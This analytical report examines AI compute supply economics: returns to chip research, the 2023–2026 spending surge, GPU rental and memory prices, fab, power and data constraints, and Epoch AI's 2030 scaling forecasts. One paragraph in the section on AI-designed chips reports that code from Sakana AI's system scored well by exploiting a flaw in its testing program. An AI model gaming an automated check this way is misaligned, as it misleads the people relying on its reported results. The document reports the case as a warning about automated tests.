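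*GATE* assumes that extra money speeds up research much less. It uses a λ of 0.4 for research labour and assumes that a 1% increase in spending raises the amount of labour by only 0.35%. Multiplying the two gives a λ of 0.14 for spending, so doubling the world's budget for chip research would speed up progress by only 10%. Dividing 0.14 by the model's parameter for diminishing returns, 0.0769, gives a long-run r of about 1.8 per dollar. Dividing the λ of 0.4 for labour by the same parameter gives 5.2, which is Davidson's estimate.

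*GATE* takes the 0.4 from work on Stockfish, a chess program, because the data on it were by far the best available. Unlike chip research, though, improving a chess program doesn't require a fab. The model's upper value for the spending exponent is 1, at which doubling the budget would double the pace. The evidence therefore hardly limits what a sudden surge in chip research would achieve, even though the long-run trend is fairly well documented.

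### What AI has done for chips so far

Human researchers did nearly all the work behind these estimates. The best-known case of AI doing part of it is AlphaChip, a Google system that arranges components on a chip. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described it in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021). The system places large blocks of memory and other components one at a time, then receives a score based on estimated wire length and how crowded the layout is. It learns by trial and error to raise that score. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of Google's engineers on power use, speed and area.

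Google has used the method in several generations of its TPUs. In 2024, it reported that AlphaChip had laid out 25 blocks of its sixth-generation TPU with wires 6.2% shorter on average than in layouts by human experts. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the TPU designs are secret.

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method on public designs. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they reported that the method generally did worse than a commercial tool and than simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that searches for better layouts by trying random changes. Chip-design researcher Igor Markov argued in *The False Dawn* (2023) that the *Nature* paper had left out data and comparisons needed to support its claims.

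Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They said that the San Diego team had skipped a central part of the method, training the system on earlier chips first, and had used far less computing power. They also noted that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. *Nature* had attached a warning to the original paper in 2023. After a further review, it removed the warning in 2024 and published an addendum with more detail. The paper remains published, but researchers still disagree about how much better the method is than good conventional tools.

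Even Google's own figures would provide little evidence about r. Wires that are 6.2% shorter save some power and may allow a faster chip, but they don't make compute 6.2% cheaper. Layout is also only one stage of design, and improving it doesn't change the manufacturing process.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can work on a wider range of problems. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. One of its proposals removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, but according to the company's technical report, conventional design software independently found the same improvement.

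AlphaEvolve's larger gains came from using existing chips better. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another change made an important operation in training the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Google measured both improvements on its own systems. When compute per dollar grows 49% a year, gains of 0.7% and 1% equal about six and nine days of progress.

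Automatic tests can also mislead. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it said could speed up common operations on Nvidia chips by 10 to 100 times. Outside users found that some of the code was slower than the original and had scored well by exploiting a flaw in the testing program. Sakana acknowledged the problem and revised its claims. Outsiders found the error quickly because anyone could run the code, but they could not have checked a layout inside a secret chip this way.

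For AI research more broadly, Cunningham and colleagues report that surveys and benchmarks show AI becoming more useful for finding better algorithms. But they consider direct measures of its contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces, to be among the biggest unknowns, and they ask AI companies to publish them. Similar figures from chip makers would need to separate circuit design from process development, where engineers still have to wait for a test wafer to try each new idea.

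## Market evidence: what happened when spending surged

Better transistors take years to reach the factory, so companies that want more compute next quarter have to compete for what existing plants can make. Between 2023 and 2026, their budgets grew much faster than chipmaking capacity could. The boom is therefore unusually good evidence about the short-run supply curve, although other things changed at the same time.

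### What the largest buyers spent

Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft account for much of the demand. By the Financial Times' count, their capital spending was about $410 billion in 2025, and after their first-quarter results they planned about $725 billion for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that their plans went from a little over $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, since all the early guidance points to higher spending.

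Microsoft lowered its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said at the same time that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft had the money but could not spend it on schedule, as one would expect where the supply curve is steep.

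The companies are also running short of cash to spend. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capex, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had negative free cash flow of $45 billion in the third quarter. Further growth on this scale would depend heavily on lenders and investors.

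Part of the rise in capex paid for higher prices. TrendForce, a market-research firm, forecast in *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) that memory and storage chips would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected total capex to grow 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. If capex was 100 in 2025, spending on memory and storage would rise from 93 in 2026 to 202 in 2027, while spending on processors, buildings, power and everything else would fall 9%, from 105 to 95.

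The 2027 share looks too high. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment together, and memory is only one part of a server. But even a much smaller share would mean capex totals overstate how much more compute the companies are getting.

### Rental prices

The rent for Nvidia's H100 fell during most of the boom. A price history shown beside SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* has the midpoint for one-year contracts dropping from $3.05 an hour in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. Annual spending on AI chips grew fivefold between 2023 and 2025, but chip makers shipped so many more chips that renters paid less.

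The one-year rental rate rose 38% to $2.35 by March 2026, although most people in the market had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips came into service. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* bases this rate on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies, and attributes the rise mainly to demand for AI agents and for generated images and video. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

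Supply problems made the shortage worse. When memory prices jumped in January, server makers raised AI server prices by more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled purchases. AI developers also renewed their leases on old H100s, so those chips never came back on the market.

Measures of the H100's rental price differ considerably on what happened next. SemiAnalysis publishes a composite that combines survey data with prices from cloud companies and marketplaces. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of transactions with the median price in 36 listings.

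| H100 rent per hour | October 2025 | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts, midpoint (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $2.35 | Series ends in April, at $2.40 |
| Spot-contract composite (SemiAnalysis) | $2.84 | $2.80 | $2.82 |
| Transaction index (EconoTimes) | | | $2.74 |
| Median advertised price (EconoTimes) | | | $3.53 |

The composite hardly moved while the one-year rate rose by more than a third. SemiAnalysis explains that cloud companies usually set a fixed price for chips rented on demand and rarely change it, so a shortage reduces the number of available chips before it affects posted prices. Its price history lists on-demand H100s at $2.20 to $3.00 in January 2026 and as sold out from February.

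H100 rents were still high in the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that they had risen 35% since January, according to figures the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published in October using market data from Ornn. SemiAnalysis' one-year rate had already risen about as much by April, so if the two sources describe the same market, rents changed little over the summer. In the Ornn data, rents rose much more for the H200 (160%) and the B200 (120%). Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in showing that demand is strong.

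In the latest weekly figures, for the week to 28 November, rental prices rose for the H100, H200 and B200 but fell for the B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The article's "implied" B200 price of $9.52 an hour is more than twice the $3.68 in SemiAnalysis' composite, so its figures are useful mainly for the direction of the changes.

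### Memory prices

DRAM contract prices were still falling in early 2025. The industry's revenue was $27.0 billion in the first quarter of 2025, according to a TrendForce summary in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. Revenue reached $53.6 billion in the fourth quarter, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026 it was $192.6 billion, according to TrendForce data in MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*.

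DRAM prices rose faster than forecasters expected. TrendForce first expected prices of conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM, to rise 8% to 13% in the last quarter of 2025. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised that forecast to 18% to 23% at the end of October. A month later, the forecast for the same quarter was 45% to 50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025).

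DRAM contract prices are now rising more slowly. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* gives increases of about 80% in the second quarter of 2026, 40% in the third and an estimated 20% in the fourth. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a lower TrendForce forecast of 10% to 15% for the fourth quarter. For 2027, EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports quarterly forecasts that shrink from 5–10% to 0–5%. Together, these 2027 forecasts would leave prices at the end of the year 8% to 31% higher than a year earlier.

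In the last week of November, TrendForce cut its forecasts for 2027 memory revenue, according to *集邦下修2027年記憶體產值預估 NAND價格轉跌、DRAM漲幅收斂*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. The firm now expects an oversupply of NAND, the chips used for storage, and falling NAND prices. Chinese cloud companies had reduced their storage orders because they couldn't get enough GPUs. They had also cut some DRAM orders, but North American companies immediately took that supply.

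Two days later TrendForce published scenarios for DRAM, reported in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*. In the base case, contract prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. In the pessimistic case, they start to fall in the last quarter of 2027 because server makers run down their inventories, smaller cloud companies invest less and the United States tightens export controls.

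Memory makers disagree. The head of Micron said in September that supply would be much tighter in the company's 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026, and SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. Digitec's *Trendforce* points out that both companies spoke before most of the signs of easing appeared, and were talking about all memory, including HBM. The companies also benefit in price negotiations if customers expect a long shortage. TrendForce's forecasts for late 2025 were badly wrong within weeks, so its dates for 2028 also deserve little confidence.

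Nvidia's November results showed no easing in spending. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* reports data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October, 110% more than a year earlier. The company forecast total revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter. Its commitments to suppliers had more than tripled in six months, from $119 billion to $390 billion. According to Tom's Hardware, the latest increase came mainly from multiyear contracts for memory.

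### Why factories could not catch up

The scarcest inputs in 2026 were advanced logic wafers and memory. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) explain in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that the main AI chip designers all moved to TSMC's N3 manufacturing process at about the same time. Phones and personal computers had previously used most of the N3 capacity. In March, Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

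TSMC can't just install more machines, because they need to be in a cleanroom (a hall with filtered air) and its cleanrooms are full. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and took more than three years to reach volume production there. It also reacted late. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's annual capex didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for another two years.

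In the meantime, AI companies can get more wafers if other buyers give them up. Chiam and colleagues calculate that 5% of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for about 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, and 25% would be enough for about 700,000, if memory and packaging were available.

Reallocation makes supply to AI buyers more elastic than total supply. If ε is the elasticity of total supply, s the AI buyers' share of output and η the percentage by which other customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, then

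elasticity facing AI buyers = [ε + (1 − s) × η] ÷ s.

If total output is fixed (ε = 0) and η is 0.5, AI buyers face a supply elasticity of 1.17 when they take 30% of output, 0.33 at 60%, and only 0.08 at 86%. The early years of a boom can therefore make supply look more elastic than it will be later, because AI buyers still have many other customers to outbid.

Memory makers are also short of cleanroom space, and a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of conventional DRAM. Chiam and colleagues expect nearly four times as much for HBM4, the next generation. They estimate that a 25% fall in sales of phones and other consumer devices would free memory equal to almost 80% of the year's HBM demand. But because HBM takes about three times the wafer capacity per bit, the freed capacity would produce only about 27% of that demand.

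High prices for conventional DRAM also weakened the incentive to make HBM. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* finds that the two sold for nearly the same price per bit, although HBM cost about three times as much to make. To get more HBM, chip designers would have to pay more than they did under existing contracts. They can also redesign their products to use less HBM. According to IT之家, Nvidia was considering HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra chip. The same supply of memory dies would then be enough for 50% more GPUs, each with a third less memory.

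Advanced packaging was one of the main constraints earlier in the boom, but by March 2026 the shortage was easing. TSMC had expanded its packaging lines, and customers could send some of the work to other firms, such as ASE and Amkor, or use a competing method from Intel. TSMC also had little reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafer supply could fill. Packaging shows that a shortage can ease within a few years when expansion doesn't depend on a new leading-edge fab and several firms can do the work.

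Power is also slow to expand, because a new site may need a substation, transmission lines and permits, which a buyer can't speed up much by paying more. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically waited about five years after applying for a grid connection, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Companies can avoid part of the wait by installing gas turbines, but SemiAnalysis reports that AI demand has raised turbine prices too. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* mentions votes against data centres in the American midterm elections, which could make new sites harder to build.

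### Why memory makers hold back

Samsung and SK Hynix, which together have about 70% of the DRAM market, told investors in late 2025 that they would be cautious about expanding and put profitability first. TrendForce's *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (2025) reports this, citing the Korean newspaper Hankyung. Memory makers have since begun building fabs that should open by 2028, around when TrendForce's base case has prices falling.

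A large producer can lose money by expanding even if demand stays strong. Suppose a firm makes a third of the world's memory and adds enough capacity to raise world output by 10%. If the elasticity of demand is 0.3, the price has to fall about 27% before buyers will take the extra chips. The firm sells 30% more at a price 27% lower, so its revenue falls by about 5%, and it also has to pay for the new fab. If a competitor builds the fab instead, the firm suffers the same fall in price without any extra sales. Each firm therefore prefers that nobody expands, but worries that its competitors will expand without it.

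The last bust explains much of the caution. During the pandemic, people bought more computers and phones, and memory was scarce and profitable. In 2022 demand fell, and device makers stopped ordering while they used up their stocks. Micron's revenue dropped from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in 2023, and a profit of $8.7 billion became a loss of $5.8 billion. Memory makers cut production and investment, which probably left them with fewer cleanrooms when AI demand surged.

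Changes in how much memory buyers keep in stock can cause a swing like this even when they use memory at a constant rate. A server maker might normally keep four weeks' worth in stock. In a shortage it decides to hold eight, so it orders 17 weeks' worth in a 13-week quarter. When it feels safe again and returns to four, it orders only 9 weeks' worth in a quarter, 47% less. If new fabs open in that quarter, producers have more to sell just as customers order less. The producers keep the fabs running because most of the cost is already spent, and the price collapses.

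This boom shows signs of similar behaviour. SemiAnalysis describes cloud companies rushing to buy hardware before prices rise further, which pushes prices up more. TrendForce's pessimistic scenario depends on the reverse process, with the whole supply chain running down its stocks. Long-term contracts could soften the fall if customers honour them, but they expire, and a customer in trouble may ask to renegotiate.

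### What large buyers pay

The largest AI developers mostly avoid the spot market. SemiAnalysis describes four- or five-year contracts for clusters that draw 50 to 100 megawatts or more, equivalent to roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The cloud company can borrow against such a contract, and the developer gets a fixed price. On Amazon's spot market, customers in early 2026 were competing to pay $14 an hour for a B200. In China, SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports a five-year H100 quote in October that was about 3% below a one-year quote from another region.

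Memory buyers are divided in the same way. According to MegaObzor, price caps in long-term contracts covered nearly half of DRAM purchases by the fourth quarter of 2026. If half of all memory sells at a capped price of 100 and the rest at 300, buyers pay 200 on average, and a price index based on the uncapped half would overstate the average price by 50%. But a buyer who wants more than its contract allows pays 300 for each additional unit, so the uncapped price determines the cost of expansion.

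Long-term contracts also make the rest of the market more volatile. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, reports that new long-term agreements are worsening the shortage for 2027. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% over two or three quarters. Total production is unlikely to fall that far, since TrendForce expects it to keep growing. The figure makes more sense as a forecast of the supply available to buyers without long-term agreements. If makers raise the share of output promised to contract customers from 80% to 90%, and total production stays the same, the supply left for everyone else halves.

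### Whether compute costs more or earns more

Owners of H100s had already paid for their chips when rents rose, so the increase did not reflect a higher cost of making them. At $2.35 an hour instead of $1.70, a chip rented out 90% of the time brings in about $5,100 more a year for the same work. Renters paid more because they could earn more with the chip, or because the alternatives had become scarce. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. If so, rents could rise much further before customers cut back.

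For memory, too, most of the increase seems to have gone to profit. TechInsights expects Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to generate about $300 billion in free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, some 65% more than in the entire previous decade. Cloud companies still pay more for memory, and may buy fewer servers as a result. But high profits can shrink once new fabs open, whereas higher production costs would last.

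Higher demand must have been the main reason prices rose, although expensive memory also kept some servers off the market. If supply had shrunk while demand stayed the same, buyers would have got less computing power. Li estimates that the combined peak speed of all AI chips sold to date instead grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

Estimating the elasticity of supply requires measuring how prices and deliveries respond to a change in demand that is unrelated to production costs. The Chinese cloud companies' cut in storage orders comes close to such a change, since they cut because GPUs were scarce. A usable test would also need the prices buyers paid for identical products, the quantities makers delivered, and the changes in inventories, and it would have to compare the result with the expansion makers had already planned.

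Headline price and revenue figures are a poor guide to the elasticity of supply. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM contract prices rose about 40% while revenue rose 24.5%. The 40% increase probably applied only to some sales, with prices rising less on the rest. If it had applied to all sales, makers would have sold 11% less because the price went up, which would be a negative elasticity of supply.

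Revenue over a longer period gives a rough range for the elasticity. DRAM revenue grew 7.1-fold between the first quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Dividing that growth by an assumed growth in the number of bits sold gives the change in average price, from which we can calculate the elasticity.

| Assumed growth in bits sold | Rise in average price | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
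| 10% | 6.5-fold | 0.05 |
| 30% | 5.5-fold | 0.15 |
| 50% | 4.8-fold | 0.26 |
| 100% | 3.6-fold | 0.55 |

Even if makers had doubled their output of bits in those 18 months, the elasticity would be only about 0.5. The true response to price was probably smaller than each row implies, because makers would have expanded somewhat anyway. A shift towards HBM has the opposite effect, because it uses wafer capacity that could have made more bits of conventional DRAM.

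At an elasticity of 0.15, doubling total spending on memory buys about 9% more of it and raises the price by 83%. AI companies did better by outbidding phone and computer makers, but they can do so only while those makers still buy a large share of the memory. The estimate covers too short a period to include most of the new fabs the boom has paid for.

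## Engineering forecasts: how far supply can stretch

New fabs and power lines take years to build, so the market record from 2023 to 2026 can't show how much compute the industry could supply in 2030. Engineering forecasts try to answer that question from the bottom up. The forecaster lists everything that a very large AI system needs, estimates how much of each input could be available by a given year, and works out how large a system each amount would support. The scarcest input then sets the forecast:

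feasible scale = the lowest of the ceilings on power, chips, data and so on.

The method treats any input missing from the list as unlimited. It also has to be applied carefully when the ceilings are uncertain. If each of four inputs has a 70% chance of being sufficient, and the chances are independent, there is only a 24% chance that all four are sufficient. In practice the chances are linked, because a company that orders more chips also arranges more power.

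### The 2024 study of scaling to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* applied this method to the largest training runs. The compute used in such runs had been growing about fourfold a year and had reached 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Six more years at that rate would bring it to 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The table gives the ceilings for 2030, with chips counted in H100 equivalents (the number of H100s with the same peak speed).

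| Input | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | Company plans and statements by utilities |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | Past growth of data centres, assumed shares |
| Chips for one run | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | Suppliers' expansion plans, assumed shares |
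| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | Estimated size of the web, a guess at the value of images |
| Communication delay | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Measured delays, assumptions about model design |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, so the trend could continue until 2030. It expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips.

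The trend held at first. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times the 2024 record, well ahead of fourfold growth a year. Developers have disclosed little about their largest models since early 2025, so nobody outside the companies can say whether training compute has kept to the trend in 2026.

### Power

To estimate how much power a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need in 2030, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts including servers and cooling. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, shorter number formats to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

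Epoch AI assumed that American data centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW. It subtracted 60 GW for ordinary computing, which left 30 GW for AI. The largest company might hold a third of that and use 80% of its share, about 8 GW, for one training run. Because the AI figure is the difference between two large numbers, it is sensitive to small errors in either. A total 10% higher would leave 30% more power for AI.

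AI companies now plan to expand much faster than this. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, and the company forecasts a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027. The 2024 study put the largest company's capacity at about 10 GW in 2030. OpenAI would pass that level three years early if it meets its forecast, although some of its capacity may be outside the United States.

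Single sites are growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the record would rise from 1 GW to 5 GW, the top of the study's range, in just under two years. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months. Together, the two rates imply that computing speed per watt at the record sites improved by about 43% a year, compared with the study's figure of 28%, which was based on GPUs since 2010. The faster rate may not last, because the period is short and includes the change to Blackwell.

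The power supply seems to be growing faster than the study projected, but its assumption that 80% of a company's power goes to one training run now looks too high. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and inference each use roughly a third of AI power. With a third instead of 80%, the study's 30 GW would provide about 3.3 GW for the largest run, too little for 2 × 10^29 FLOP under the study's other assumptions.

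Newer forecasts for the largest systems of 2030 are close to the study's 6 GW or somewhat higher. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, expect the largest training runs to draw 4 to 16 GW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled data on more than 500 systems. If their growth continues, the leading machine in June 2030 will need 9 GW and two million chips costing $200 billion, according to *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* from PYMNTS. The Information cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that demand from all data centres could reach 156 GW by 2030.

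McKinsey's figure is for potential demand, which the grid may not be able to meet. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports a warning from the rating agency Moody's that a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs.

Delay is a bigger obstacle to supplying electricity than price. In the 2024 study, building and running gas plants with carbon capture would have added only about 20% to the cost of H100s. Epoch AI expected this to rise to 40% by 2030, because chips were getting cheaper faster than they were getting more energy-efficient. But transmission lines typically took about ten years to complete, and transformers could take two years to arrive.

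### Chips

The 2024 study assumed that AI chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would become 44% faster each year. Together, these rates mean the compute that chip makers sell would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. Actual sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrived.

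The study's central estimate for 2030, which allowed 100 million H100 equivalents for one training run, also looks reachable. If that run gets 26% of all AI chips, the share Epoch AI estimated, the world would need about 385 million H100 equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, so the total would have to grow 81% a year to reach 385 million by the end of 2030. That is slower than in 2025, when the total tripled.

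The study was less accurate about which parts would run short. Epoch AI expected the main constraints to be packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rather than wafers, since H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity in 2024. Memory did run short, but so did advanced wafers, while packaging became easier to get.

The wafer shortage could slow growth in the supply of compute later in the decade. AI companies have expanded quickly by outbidding makers of phones and computers for wafers, but on Chiam and colleagues' estimates, few N3 wafers will be left to take from those makers in 2027. After that, supply can grow only about as fast as wafer output and chip design allow. The 2024 study projected that the output of advanced wafers would grow 5% to 20% a year. With chips getting 44% faster each year, compute sales would grow only 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year.

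If TSMC raised its capital spending by 50% a year, the historical link between its spending and its capacity suggests that wafer output would grow 27% a year and compute sales 1.8-fold a year. Even that compute estimate may be too high, because some of the 44% yearly gain in performance per chip came from putting more silicon into each one, as in the two-die B200, which uses up wafers faster.

The newest forecasts of chip output are mostly in dollars. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow 75% in its next financial year, up from an earlier forecast of 70%, according to Hindustan Times' *'We've got this'*. If performance per dollar improves by 30% to 49%, Nvidia would sell 2.3 to 2.6 times as much compute as the year before. Nvidia has also committed to buying $203 billion of components and capacity in that year, Tom's Hardware reports.

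TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to approach $920 billion in 2027. But EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the revenue growth to more expensive components, which don't add compute. Shipments of Google's TPUs are a more direct measure. By Epoch AI's count, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power grew even more, doubling to 2 million H100 equivalents, because the newer chips are faster.

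### Data and communication delay

The ceiling on data depends on how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Under the rule that Epoch AI used, a model should see about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For D tokens, this gives

training compute = 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D².

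Twice as much data therefore supports four times as much compute. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs roughly 800 trillion tokens. Images and video could supply the rest, but Epoch AI had to guess how many text tokens one image or one second of video is equivalent to. It used 22, from a range of 2 to 290.

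No known run has come close to this ceiling. By the same rule, Grok 4's compute would require about 41 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the text on the web. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that natural text will run out around the time that growth in training compute slows, after a point between 2027 and 2029, to between a quarter and a third of its present pace. Progress comparable to that of the six years since ChatGPT could then take 20 to 25 years.

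That forecast depends on whether training models to reason gives them new abilities or mostly brings out what they have already learned from text. AI-generated data could also help. Epoch AI calculated that producing enough of it might only double the compute a training run needs, but called the calculation very speculative.

Communication delay limits training because a model's layers must run one after another. Developers process data in batches and update the model after each one. They can enlarge the batches to do more work in parallel, but beyond some size the extra data adds little. A training run therefore takes at least the delay per layer, times the number of layers, times the number of batches. With a delay of 120 microseconds per layer and batches of 60 million tokens, Epoch AI found that a nine-month run could reach 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Longer delays between servers reduced this to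 7 × 10^30.

A later Epoch AI paper, as summarised by Longterm Wiki, puts the final limit at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, within the 2024 range. But it finds that runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP become inefficient on current hardware, because chips spend longer moving data than calculating. A run ten times that size would be possible, but each useful operation would cost more. Larger batches or faster connections could raise the 2 × 10^28 threshold.

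### Money

The 2024 study did not settle whether anyone would pay for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which by its estimate would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. The run would take almost 20 million H100 equivalents. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as a $26,000 H100, so GB300s with that much computing power would have cost about $230 billion.

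If performance per dollar keeps improving by 30% to 49% a year, the price of the chips will fall to between $46 billion and $79 billion by the end of 2029. Chips make up 39% of a data centre's cost in Bernstein's breakdown, so at that share the whole site would cost between $120 billion and $200 billion. Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 alone, so the largest companies could afford it.

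Spending forecasts beyond 2026 differ in which companies they include and how fast they expect growth to slow. The bank UBS forecasts total AI capex, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. TrendForce counts all capex by nine American and Chinese cloud companies, as Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports. Moody's covers five large American cloud companies and their smaller rival CoreWeave, according to Key4biz.

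| Capex, trillions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| TrendForce | 0.96 | over 1.5 | |
| Moody's | over 0.8 | over 1.0 | |

The Information combines McKinsey's 156 GW with the cost of a gigawatt to get a total investment of nearly $7 trillion by 2030. UBS's figures for the three years through 2028 add up to $3.9 trillion. That leaves about $1.5 trillion a year for 2029 and 2030, so the total could reach $7 trillion without annual spending growing after 2028.

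Companies have already signed contracts for much of this. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised to spend more than $3 trillion, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not yet begun and $1.9 trillion is for other purchases. Some of the payments stretch over decades, and not all of them are for data centres.

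The six companies in Moody's forecast generated $644 billion after dividends in the year to June 2026, less than they plan to spend this year. Moody's thinks most of the large ones can take on more debt, but warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually slow spending.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that lenders are unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its evidence is nearly $50 billion of debt raised for data centres and TPUs that Anthropic will use, even though Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the programme. Broadcom guarantees most of the TPU debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part but wanted 8.5% on the part without a guarantee, which is also repaid last. The guarantee makes borrowing cheaper, but Broadcom's income also depends on AI demand. If demand collapsed, Anthropic might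 stop paying just as Broadcom was losing sales.

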